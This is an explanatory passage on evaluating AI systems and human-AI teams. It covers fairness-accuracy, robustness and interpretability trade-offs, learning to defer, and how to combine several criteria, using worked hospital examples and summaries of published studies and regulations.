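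If the hospital requires a gap of at most 3 points, the lowest possible number of errors rises from 50 to 52. No such requirement could bring it below 50, because every option that meets the requirement was already available without it:

lowest loss among permitted options ≥ lowest loss among all options

In *Disciplining deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) uses this inequality to explain why both fairness and interpretability might reduce accuracy, since each restricts the models a developer may choose. But accuracy doesn't always fall. A limit of 10 points would exclude none of the hospital's options, and a fifth option with 50 errors and a gap of 2 points would meet the stricter limit with no loss of accuracy. Fazelpour notes that developers can often find several models that are about equally accurate but differ in fairness.

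The inequality also holds only for the data the hospital uses to compare its options. A constraint can improve accuracy on new patients if it stops a model from learning chance patterns in a small data set. Limited data also makes the frontier uncertain, and Fallah and colleagues show that the resulting errors can affect one group more than another.

A hospital that has tried four options knows only the frontier of those four. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) criticises earlier methods for searching a restricted set of decision rules, because such a search can't establish whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. It derives an outer limit for the frontier from each person's probability of the outcome. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) also estimates the frontier from such probabilities. Both depend on good estimates of the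 probabilities.

### Fairness and accuracy

The measured loss of accuracy from a fairness constraint varies widely. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports one experiment, on a standard data set of people's incomes, in which a 50% improvement in statistical parity reduced accuracy by only 2%. Elsewhere in its experiments, an improvement of that size reduced accuracy by nearly 33%.

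Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, questioned whether making a model fairer substantially reduces its accuracy in practice. They studied four settings where an organisation can help only a limited number of cases: mental-health outreach, housing inspections, support for students at risk of dropping out, and help for school projects seeking donations.

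The outreach programme, in Johnson County, Kansas, could contact 500 people with a history of mental-health needs who had previously been in jail. A model selected those most likely to return to jail. Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, the share of the 500 who did return. They measured fairness by comparing each group's recall, the share of those who returned whom the model had selected.

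Before adjustment, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The researchers then used earlier data to set a separate cut-off score for each group, equalising recall while keeping the total at 500. On later data, recall for the two groups was nearly equal. In an initial test comparing white and non-white people, precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points across the models. The adjustment changed precision by less than one percentage point in all four settings.

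An invented example shows how equalising recall can sacrifice so few correct choices. Suppose it means replacing 30 white people just above the cut-off with 30 Black people just below it. If 50% of those removed would have returned to jail, compared with 47% of those added, the programme loses about one correct choice in 500.

Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that making predictions fairer would reduce accuracy more if a programme had room for many more people, or if the data predicted one group's outcomes much less well. Their result may not apply to a bail court, which decides about every defendant.

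Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) found in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* that fairness and accuracy improved together in US property taxes. Local officials estimate what each home is worth and tax the owner accordingly. If they value a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $1 million home at $900,000, a 1% tax takes 1.2% of the cheaper home's true value but only 0.9% of the expensive one's. About 98% of counties had this regressive pattern. A major cause is that officials often have too little information about each home, which pulls their estimates towards the local average.

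Using data on 26 million sales, the researchers simulated what would happen if valuation models had more information:

| Information added | Counties tested | Significant change in both accuracy and fairness | Both improved | One improved, the other worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More details of each property | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data on the neighbourhood | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

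These experiments don't contradict the inequality, because they added information instead of imposing a fairness constraint, and new information can move the frontier. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where officials already do nearly as well as their data allow.

More accurate home valuations can still make a property tax less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals may correct mistakes, but they mostly reduce the taxes of people with expensive homes.

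### Robustness and accuracy

In image recognition, robustness often has a narrower meaning than lasting performance. It means resistance to attacks that change an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model misclassify it. Adversarial training protects against these attacks by altering training images in the most damaging way and teaching the model to classify them correctly.

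In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that protecting a model against attack can reduce its accuracy. They constructed a task with one strong clue that is right 95% of the time and many weak clues that together are almost always right. An attacker can make small changes so that the weak clues point to the wrong answer, but can't reverse the strong one.

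To be right 99% of the time without an attack, a model must usually follow the weak clues when they disagree with the strong one. The strong clue is wrong in 5% of cases, so the model can misclassify at most a fifth of these. Under attack, the clues disagree in the 95% of cases where the strong clue is right. These cases look the same as those where the strong clue is wrong, so the model follows the weak clues at least four times in five. Its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. A model that used only the strong clue would be right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

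The theorem shows that the conflict can come from the task itself rather than from poor training. It doesn't show that real images have this structure, and people can usually recognise a slightly altered photograph. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, but the benefit shrank and then reversed as they added more.

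In practice, adversarially trained models have been much less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 of them with models trained in the standard way:

| Images and attack | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Difference from a standard model of the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, weaker attack | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points |
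| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The last column uses only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a standard model with exactly the same architecture. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer methods may do better.

Whether robustness is worth the lower accuracy on ordinary images depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a standard model is right on 95% of ordinary images and none of the attacked ones, while a robust model is right on 87% of ordinary images and 53% of attacked ones. The robust model makes fewer errors only if attackers alter more than about 13% of the images. The threshold would be lower if errors under attack did more harm than other errors, as they might in fraud detection.

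Some of the loss in ordinary accuracy also comes from the training method. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), training an existing method against stronger attacks lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 82.05% to 78.82% and raised its accuracy under attack only from 50.70% to 51.09%. The paper's new method achieved 82.76% on ordinary images and 50.71% under attack, a small improvement over the original method with no loss of robustness on this measure.

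Accuracy can also conflict with robustness to distribution shift. Suppose that applicants who reach a lender through a particular website repay unusually well during a promotion. A model that learns this will be more accurate until the promotion ends. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) proposes relying on features that cause the outcome, such as income, because these should remain predictive when conditions change. But the lender would have to know which features are causes, and its model would still be somewhat less accurate during the promotion.

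### Explainability and accuracy

Black boxes are models that are too complex for people to follow or are kept secret by their owners. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects as a myth many developers' assumption that accuracy necessarily requires a black box. Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models, which people can follow directly, instead of adding explanations to black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any useful simplification must sometimes be wrong.

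Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed data set. Because the team could understand the results, it found and corrected problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. In criminal justice, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

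Recent comparisons support Rudin's view of accuracy for data in tables. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 data sets and scored each by the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The best average, 0.919, came from an explainable boosting machine, which adds up contributions from individual features and pairs of features. Two leading black-box methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, each averaged 0.917. More compact models, which may be easier to read, averaged between 0.905 and 0.912.

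The best method depends on the task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found no stable ranking for classification. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), explainable boosting machines outperformed XGBoost on a set of regression tasks but did not outperform every black-box method. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), models that add up separate contributions lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features. Results on tabular data are also weak evidence about images, where even Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains.

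Simplicity can also conflict with fairness. Sushant Agarwal's *Trade-offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* proves, within a formal framework, that for any simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. The result doesn't mean that every complex model is better, or that the improvement is large.

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested whether people understand interpretable models better than black-box ones. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. The models predicted which students would fail or which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one black-box and one interpretable model, predicted an output from each and identified its most important feature.

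Participants did about equally well with both kinds of model, and found the interpretable ones more confusing. When they saw a decision tree, they often chose the feature at the top even if another was more important.

In both settings, the most accurate black box was right 89% of the time and the most accurate interpretable model 88%. But tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so a model's precision on the quarter it ranked highest mattered more, and this was 85% for the black box and 78% for the interpretable model.

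However, the black box with that advantage was XGBoost, and the participants used a random forest instead. The random forest's precision on houses was 78%, the same as the decision tree's. The study therefore doesn't show that people understood the more accurate model equally well. Bell and colleagues also told all participants which features were most important overall, so even the black box was partly explained. An agency would need to test the models it might use.

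### Teaching an AI when to defer

In these comparisons, researchers measured how accurate models were without a person making the final decision. An AI can also be trained for a team in which it decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argue in *Predict Responsibly* that the AI's uncertainty isn't enough to decide which cases to pass. If an AI is unsure about a rare skin cancer but the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the AI should decide. If the doctor is biased against a group of patients, the AI should pass fewer of that group's cases.

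They train the AI to minimise the loss of the whole team, with a penalty for unfairness:

total loss = sum over cases of [(1 − *s*) × AI's loss + *s* × (person's loss + γ)] + α × gap

Here *s* is 1 if the AI passes the case to the person and 0 if the AI decides it. The penalty γ discourages passing too many cases, and α sets the weight given to fairness. The gap is the average of the differences between groups in false positive rates and false negative rates. It is calculated from the final decisions, whether the person or the AI made them.

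A simplified example uses total error rates for the gap. Suppose a clinician has time for only 100 of 200 patients, who belong to two equal groups:

| | Errors by AI | Errors by clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 100 patients | 20 | 8 |
| Group B, 100 patients | 30 | 20 |

If the clinician takes group A, the team makes 38 errors, and its accuracy differs by 22 points between the groups. If the clinician takes group B, the team makes 40 errors but is equally accurate for both groups, although neither the AI nor the clinician is when working alone. Without a fairness penalty, the system would send group A to the clinician. It would send group B instead if each point of the accuracy gap counted as more than about 0.09 errors.

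Madras and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS data and health records. They simulated three decision-makers: one accurate but trained without regard to fairness, one highly biased, and one unreliable for part of the population. With the first two, learning to defer gave better combinations of fairness and accuracy than passing cases to the decision-maker based on the AI's performance alone. With the unreliable decision-maker, the best teams were more accurate than either member, and the AI passed on more cases from the group the decision-maker judged reliably. Real people may be harder to model, especially if their behaviour changes once they receive only selected cases.

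*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses online fraud detection to illustrate the practical obstacles. The method needs a human decision on every training case, but analysts may review only about 5% of purchases, usually the hardest. With several analysts, it needs every analyst's decision on every case. Six analysts who could together review 600 different purchases a day would get through only 100 if all six had to judge each one.

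The method also ignores how many cases each analyst can handle, so it might send everything to the best one. Because the AI specialises in the cases it keeps, it may give poor advice on the others and be unable to take over when analysts are away. Fraudsters change their tactics, so the system needs retraining, but its new data will contain human decisions only on the cases it passed to analysts. Leitão and colleagues suggest training the AI on all cases first and then learning how to assign them. This would give up some specialisation to make the team more robust.

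A person who can override the AI can also undo the balance its developers chose. Suppose an algorithm recommends approving half of the applicants in each of two groups of 500, and officers may change 5% of its 1,000 recommendations. If they use all 50 changes to reject people from one group, that group's approval rate falls from 50% to 40%. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) found in a simulation that even a limited power to override can have a significant effect. They recommend telling the people who make final decisions which goals the system should serve.

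### From model properties to values

Fazelpour argues that two measured properties of a model can conflict even when the values behind them don't, partly because a measure can misrepresent the value. For example, one healthcare algorithm used patients' past spending as a measure of their medical needs, but spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients. Predicting spending more accurately could make care less fair, while a better measure of need could improve both fairness and accuracy.

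The model may also be only one part of a team. In Fazelpour's example, a clinician and two AI systems have these losses on two equally common types of patient:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second AI | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Clinician | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Clinician with first AI | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Clinician with second AI | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

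The second AI is less accurate than the first and has a larger accuracy gap between the two types of patient, but the team that uses it is more accurate and has no gap. This assumes that someone always assigns each patient to the human or the AI, whichever is better at that type.

Effects can also change over time. A lender might equalise approval rates by giving loans to people who are unlikely to repay. If they default, their credit scores fall, and the gap between groups may grow. Fazelpour doesn't claim that all conflicts disappear once we consider these effects. For example, letting more people challenge decisions may improve them but also delay them.

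The Kansas outreach programme is a useful test of this argument because its fairness measure barely reduced accuracy. The model predicted who would return to jail, not who needed mental-health care. Because unequal policing can distort jail records, the programme could have equal recall across groups for people who return to jail but unequal recall for people who need care.

Staff also have to reach the people the model selects. Suppose it identifies 20% of the people at risk in each group, and staff reach 80% of the white people on the list but only 50% of the Black people. The programme would then reach 16% of at-risk white people and 10% of at-risk Black people. If its help works, the people it reaches may stay out of jail, and a later model trained on their records could wrongly treat similar people as low-risk.

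Fazelpour mainly uses the argument to show that we can often do better than a measured trade-off suggests. The outreach programme shows that we can also do worse, since a model can appear to have no trade-off while the programme remains unfair. Rodolfa and colleagues recognise that fairness depends on how people act on predictions. To check whether the programme is fair, the county would have to record, for each group, who needed help, whom its staff reached and who benefited.

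## Ways to combine several criteria into a verdict

An organisation that has measured a team's accuracy, fairness and cost still has to decide whether to use the team. Suppose a hospital's clinicians misread 12% of scans when they work alone, and its AI misreads 9.5%. The hospital tries three designs, which pair the same clinicians with the same AI under different protocols:

| Design | Overall error | Error in the worst-served group | Minutes of clinician time per scan |
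|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 16% | 6 |
| B | 9% | 11% | 5 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 2 |

No design beats another on all three figures, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. Three reasonable rules lead to three different choices:

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lead over the AI alone, in points | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | A |
| Lowest overall error, with worst-group error of at most 12% | Excluded | 9 | 10 | B |
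| Lowest total of overall error plus half of each other figure | 19 | 17 | 16 | C |

C fails the relative accuracy test, although it is the fastest design and has the lowest worst-group error.

### One payoff function

The last rule in the table is a payoff function with the sign reversed, so lower totals are better. Its weights imply judgements that are easy to overlook. An extra minute per scan counts as much as half a percentage point of error, so an hour of clinician time counts as much as 0.3 errors. If the worst-served group makes up a quarter of patients, an error in that group counts three times as much as any other error, because it raises both the group's error rate and the overall one. If the group made up a tenth of patients, the error would count six times as much.

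These judgements are easier to discuss if the hospital starts from the consequences of each mistake. Suppose it finds the following results per 1,000 scans and tries three sets of values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed tumours | 40 | 25 | 30 |
| False alarms | 40 | 65 | 70 |
| Hours of clinician time | 100 | 83 | 33 |
| Total if each error counts as 1 and each hour as 0.2 | 100 | 107 | 107 |
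| Total if a missed tumour counts as 5 instead | 260 | 207 | 227 |
| Total if each error and each hour counts as 1 | 180 | 173 | 133 |

Each design is best under one set of weights, but the hospital may not need exact weights to choose. If an hour has a weight of 0.2 and a false alarm has a weight of 1, B is best whenever a missed tumour has a weight above about 1.4, so anyone who thinks a missed tumour is at least twice as bad as a false alarm would choose B.

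The values also affect how the team should work. Suppose a clinician thinks a scan shows a tumour with probability *p*, and a missed tumour counts as 5 while unnecessary tests count as 1. The expected loss is 5*p* from doing nothing and 1 − *p* from ordering more tests, so more tests are worthwhile if *p* is above about 17%. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. The hospital should therefore tell its clinicians the values before they start, because otherwise it will score them on a task they were not trying to do.

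Guo and colleagues also use payoffs in their framework for measuring reliance, to find out which mistakes matter. If the clinician and the AI are equally bad at some kind of scan, changing which one the team follows on those scans would gain nothing. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school admission questions from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their payoff only slightly, far less than following it on the wrong questions did.

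The same method can show that an experiment had little chance of success. In the hotel-review study where the AI was right 87% of the time, even an ideal decision-maker choosing between the person's answer and the AI's would barely have outperformed the AI.

The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with reviews. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by assuming the ideal decision-maker could learn the recorded outcomes from the cases, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. Their main results use the upper limit, which exaggerates the room for improvement, but they report that their conclusions also held with grouped cases.

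A decision theorist might argue that a complete payoff function makes separate criteria unnecessary. If it reflects the full value of every possible result, including any unfairness and lost time, the hospital by definition prefers the design with the best expected payoff. An additional rule could only lead the hospital to choose something it values less.

The argument is valid, but few hospitals could write such a function. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applies the theory of voting to AI benchmarks, points out that adding up values assumes that the values exist and are comparable. A patient representative may be sure that one design is fairer than another without being able to say how many misread scans the difference is worth. Adding up values also lets a good result on one criterion make up for a bad result on another, which may be unacceptable. For example, a bank that owes applicants an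 explanation can't withhold it just because the time saved is worth more.

A complete payoff function would also have to include the gap between groups, which is lost when payoffs are added up one decision at a time. Even a hospital with such a function would still have to measure criteria such as worst-group error and clinician time, because they are inputs to the payoff calculation.

### Required minimums

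If a hospital considers some results unacceptable whatever the benefits, it can exclude every design with those results and choose the most accurate of the rest. The 12% cap on worst-group error works this way. The hospital has to justify the cap, but it doesn't have to decide how many extra errors it would accept for a fairer design.

A balanced design can also win under a cap when no set of weights would give it the lowest total. Suppose B's figures were 9.2%, 13.5% and 5 minutes. The averages of A's and C's figures, 9%, 13% and 4 minutes, are all lower, so under any set of weights either A or C would have a lower total than B. But with a cap of 14% on worst-group error, B would be the most accurate design allowed.

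Green and Chen proposed three principles that work as minimum requirements. The accuracy principle says that people should predict more accurately with an algorithm than without it. This is a test of augmentation rather than complementarity. The reliability principle is that people should be able to judge their own accuracy and the algorithm's, and should rely on the algorithm accordingly. The fairness principle is that they should use the algorithm without bias over race, gender or other sensitive attributes.

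Green and Chen tested these principles with 1,156 people who predicted whether defendants would break the terms of pretrial release and 732 who predicted whether borrowers would default. Each person estimated the risk in 40 cases. They scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a perfect estimate scores 1 and an estimate of 50% always scores 0.75.

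Participants worked alone or with a risk score presented in one of five ways. The average scores for some of these conditions were:

| | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Person sees the risk score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Person answers first, then sees the risk score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Person sees the risk score, then learns each outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Risk score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

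Nearly every way of presenting the score met the accuracy principle, but the principle was easy to meet. In the pretrial task, unaided people did no better than they would have by always answering 50%. About 32% of the defendants in the sample broke the terms of release, so answering 30% for everyone would have scored 0.781, almost the same as the best team. A court would know the 32% rate, although the participants did not.

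No condition met the other two principles. More confident participants were not more accurate. Participants relied more on the risk score when it was more accurate in only one of the ten combinations of task and presentation, and in three they relied on it less when it was more accurate.

A pass-or-fail verdict can hide large differences in fairness, which would matter to a court that had to use a risk score. When people simply saw the score and it was higher than unaided people's estimates, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, where 1 means following the score completely. This gap of 0.38 fell to 0.07 when people gave their own answer before seeing the score. Both conditions fail the fairness principle, although the second was much less biased.

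Green and Chen set no numerical limits and judged bias by whether a difference was statistically significant, so the verdict depends on the size of the experiment. With enough participants, a team would fail for even a trivial bias, while a small experiment could miss a serious one. A fixed limit would be better, but it also needs enough data. If the hospital measured B's worst-group error of 11% on 250 patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 15%. The hospital would need about 3,800 patients from that group to narrow the interval to one percentage point either side.

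Rejecting a team for failing a minimum standard doesn't make the alternative acceptable. The fairness principle concerns how people use an algorithm, so even a biased judge can't violate it when working without one. Minimum standards can also exclude every option. If the hospital required an overall error of at most 9% and a worst-group error of at most 10%, it would have to reject all three designs or decide which limit to relax.

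Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, suggest an order for such requirements. The first is validity, meaning that the algorithm predicts what its designers intend. If it predicts something else, such as arrests instead of crime, a comparison of its error rates across groups is hard to interpret. The second is the values of the people concerned, such as fairness and transparency, and the third is reliability, meaning consistency across users, conditions and time. They call these conditions the minimum for justifying the use of an algorithm and don't claim the list is complete.

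### Rankings across several measures

Researchers who compare many language models often have no agreed values or minimums. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) tested 30 models on several measures. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the seven measures are accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on accuracy and often left other properties to separate data sets. HELM measured them together, so readers could see whether a model that did well on one measure did badly on another.

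One way to combine measures with different units is to rank the models on each one. *VHELM* (2024), an extension of HELM to models that process images, reports each model's mean win rate, the average share of comparisons it wins. In the hospital's example, C wins both of its comparisons on worst-group error and both on time, but neither on overall error. Its mean win rate is therefore 67%, compared with 50% for B and 33% for A.

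This method needs no exchange rates, but the winner can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the hospital also tests D, with figures of 9.5%, 12% and 5.5 minutes, and E, with 9.6%, 13% and 5.8 minutes. Both are worse than B on every figure:

| Mean win rate | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three designs | 33% | 50% | 67% | – | – |
| Five designs | 33% | 75% | 67% | 50% | 25% |

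B now ranks above C, although neither has changed. B gains two wins on every measure by beating D and E, while C loses to both on overall error. Someone who wanted the hospital to choose B could achieve this by entering some bad designs.

Combining the numbers instead of the ranks may not help. One common method rescales each figure so that the best design gets 0 and the worst gets 1, then adds up the results. With the original three designs, C wins with a total of 1, against 1.42 for B and 2 for A. If we add a design with 10% overall error, 16% worst-group error and 30 minutes per scan, B's total falls to 0.77 and B beats C. The new design is no better than any of the others on any figure, but including it shrinks the rescaled differences in time among them.

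A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 explains why better methods of combining ranks can't remove every problem of this kind. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) and *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) both apply it to benchmarks. Suppose we want a rule with these properties:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking from any set of rankings.
- If every measure ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too.
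- The order of two options depends only on how the measures rank those two.

Arrow proved that, with three or more options, the only rules with all three properties rank the options by a single measure. Ranking teams by accuracy alone is one such rule, and it is stable because it ignores every other measure.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmark* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark as an election in which tasks are the voters and models are the candidates. Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tasks differed in which models did best, the more irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. Adding weak models is one such change, according to the description of the software package *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024). They tested 11 benchmarks that combine ranks and 7 that combine scores, and found the same trade-off in both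 kinds. Their results concern models working alone, but criteria for teams could produce rankings that differ just as much. In the hospital's example, overall error ranks the designs in the opposite order from the other two measures.

Majority comparisons sometimes avoid the problem. C beats both A and B on two of the three measures, and adding D and E doesn't change that. But majorities can also form cycles, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. *Beyond Arrow* draws on a 1966 theorem by the economist Amartya Sen that gives a condition that rules out such cycles. The hospital's three designs meet the condition because no measure ranks B first.

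Even a consistent ranking ignores the size of each difference. A design that misread 40% of scans in every group could still win overall by ranking first on other measures, such as time and user satisfaction. A ranking also weights each measure equally, so reporting reading time and paperwork time separately would count time twice.

*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* proposes partial rankings as an alternative to a single order. A partial ranking places one option above another only when the evidence supports it. In its simplest form, it would place B above D and E and leave A, B and C unranked relative to each other. Rankings are therefore most useful for narrowing a long list of models to a few that deserve a closer look.

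### A profile of the evidence

A hospital could instead publish its evidence and let patients, managers and regulators judge it. Ferrario and colleagues develop this approach from computational reliabilism, a theory of when people have good reason to accept a computer's output. The theory extends the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, a nurse can be justified in believing a thermometer without knowing how it works.

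Computational reliabilism applies this view to simulations, algorithms and AI systems. Ferrario and colleagues apply it to a person and an AI working together under a fixed protocol. A patient has good reason to accept the team's diagnosis if the team is reliable at that task. Patients can't observe this directly, so they need evidence, which the theory divides into three families of indicators:

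| Family | Examples at a hospital |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | Past complementarity, errors in each group, stable results, clinicians catching the AI's mistakes |
| Scientific standards | A valid target, tests at other hospitals, well-calibrated confidence, an acceptable balance between missed tumours and false alarms |
| Social practices | Training, monitoring, incident reports, clear responsibility, fairness audits |

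Complementarity is strong evidence in a team's favor if the gain in accuracy is large, lasting and cheap enough. A team can be reliable even when its AI is not, if the protocol makes the person check the AI closely.

Ferrario and colleagues illustrate the theory with a mathematics student, Jack, who uses a free language model that often makes mistakes. Jack asks it for alternative calculations, checks them against textbooks and usually finds the errors. A classmate who forgot to do the homework therefore has some reason to accept Jack's answers. But nobody has properly tested the model for this work and no institution endorses it, so Ferrario and colleagues rate the pair's overall reliability as low.

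This rating seems to count missing evidence of reliability as unreliability. If Jack's checked answers are nearly always right, the process is reliable by the theory's own definition. The classmate has a harder time knowing this without the tests and endorsements, but the answers are no worse. Conversely, staff at a hospital with excellent training records could still misread many scans. A profile should therefore keep measured results separate from the practices meant to maintain them.

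The philosopher Alvarado raises a different concern, that people outside a computational system may struggle to find out why it fails. Ferrario and colleagues respond by including monitoring and escalation procedures among the indicators. Monitoring can help reveal a mistake only if someone eventually learns the right answer.

They turn the theory into a checklist of 14 items, which cover six broad topics:

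| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Use | Intended and excluded uses, the protocol, and the training and competence of users |
| Performance | Losses of the person, the AI and the team, and the size and stability of any complementarity |
| Cost | Time or money spent, the net gain, and how the institution chose its conversion rate |
| Groups | Errors and calibration in each group, reasons for the chosen fairness measure, and who acts on an audit |
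| Validity | Why the target and data suit the decision, and when uncertainty triggers human review |
| Change | Versions, events that trigger a new test, incident reports and who is responsible |

The checklist would show that the hospital's figures omit the worst-group error of the AI alone, though they include its overall error. If the AI alone takes no clinician time and its worst-group error is below 13%, its total under the weighted rule is less than C's 16, so full automation would beat all three teams. The clinician alone could not beat C, because the clinician's worst-group error must be at least the overall error of 12%, which makes the total at least 18.

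The main weakness of a profile is that it doesn't settle which design to choose. Ferrario and colleagues hold that reliability comes in degrees and that the importance of each indicator depends on the setting. One hospital could therefore choose A and another C from the same profiles, without either misapplying the theory. This flexibility helps readers with different needs, but it also makes it easy to justify a decision after making it.

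Checklists can also encourage people to assume that they will use a system once they have completed every step, which Coston and colleagues call a "deploy by default" framing. They recommend first asking whether an algorithm is appropriate for the task at all, and using open questions that prompt discussion instead of boxes to tick. The hospital's profile should include the option of using none of the three designs.

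### Existing frameworks

Current proposals for evaluating teams mostly provide lists of things to measure. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI research concentrates too much on whether AI can replace people. Their proposed measures have three dimensions:

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Team task performance | Quality and novelty of results, time and resources, stability across conditions |
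| Outcomes for people | User experience, learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance, sense of control |
| Collaboration | Communication effort, shared understanding, responsiveness, recovery from mistakes |

The list covers effects on users that an error rate doesn't measure. It leaves out differences in errors between groups of people affected by a decision, such as patients, and has no rule for combining the measures.

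Testing all of this with real people is expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing. Developers would test every AI alone, use simulated users to improve promising designs, and test with real participants mainly when a system is close to deployment. Testing the AI alone could not distinguish the hospital's three designs, because they all use the same AI. Tests with simulated users might, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulations based on language models probably underrepresent people's biases, fatigue and diversity.

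Most benchmarks for AI agents report neither cost nor fairness. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, searched more than 1,300 papers for benchmarks that would help public bodies choose an agent. They found that 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness and 77.6% reported neither. Only one paper reported both. They also considered robustness important, but did not score it because papers defined it in too many ways.

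Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers, after refining its instructions on 54 papers they had labelled themselves. The model's labels closely matched theirs for cost and fairness, but the researchers agreed with one another less about fairness than about any other property. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though only a very large error would change the overall picture. The audit also covered tests of AI agents, so it can't show how often studies of human-AI teams report these measures.

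Official frameworks cover more criteria. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. Organisations following it identify the risks in their own setting, measure them and decide how to manage them. The framework acknowledges that these properties can conflict but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

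Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act set legal requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires instructions that tell the organisation using a system about its accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and known risks, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The postponement of the high-risk rules delays these requirements until December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III.

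These articles combine minimum requirements with a published profile, but they don't set a general numerical limit for accuracy. They also concern the AI system more than the team's results. A supplier could report the AI's 9.5% error rate and provide a way to override the AI, and both would be the same under protocols A, B and C. The hospital would still have to test the three protocols to find out that one of them has a 16% error rate for one group of patients.

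### Choosing the rule in advance

A defender of the relative accuracy test could object that using many criteria lets evaluators pick whichever one suits them. In the hospital's example, a company selling A could indeed report its lead over the AI, while a company selling C could report its speed and low worst-group error. Testing more criteria also makes false positives more likely. If a design has no real advantage and the hospital tests it on ten unrelated criteria, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant benefit.

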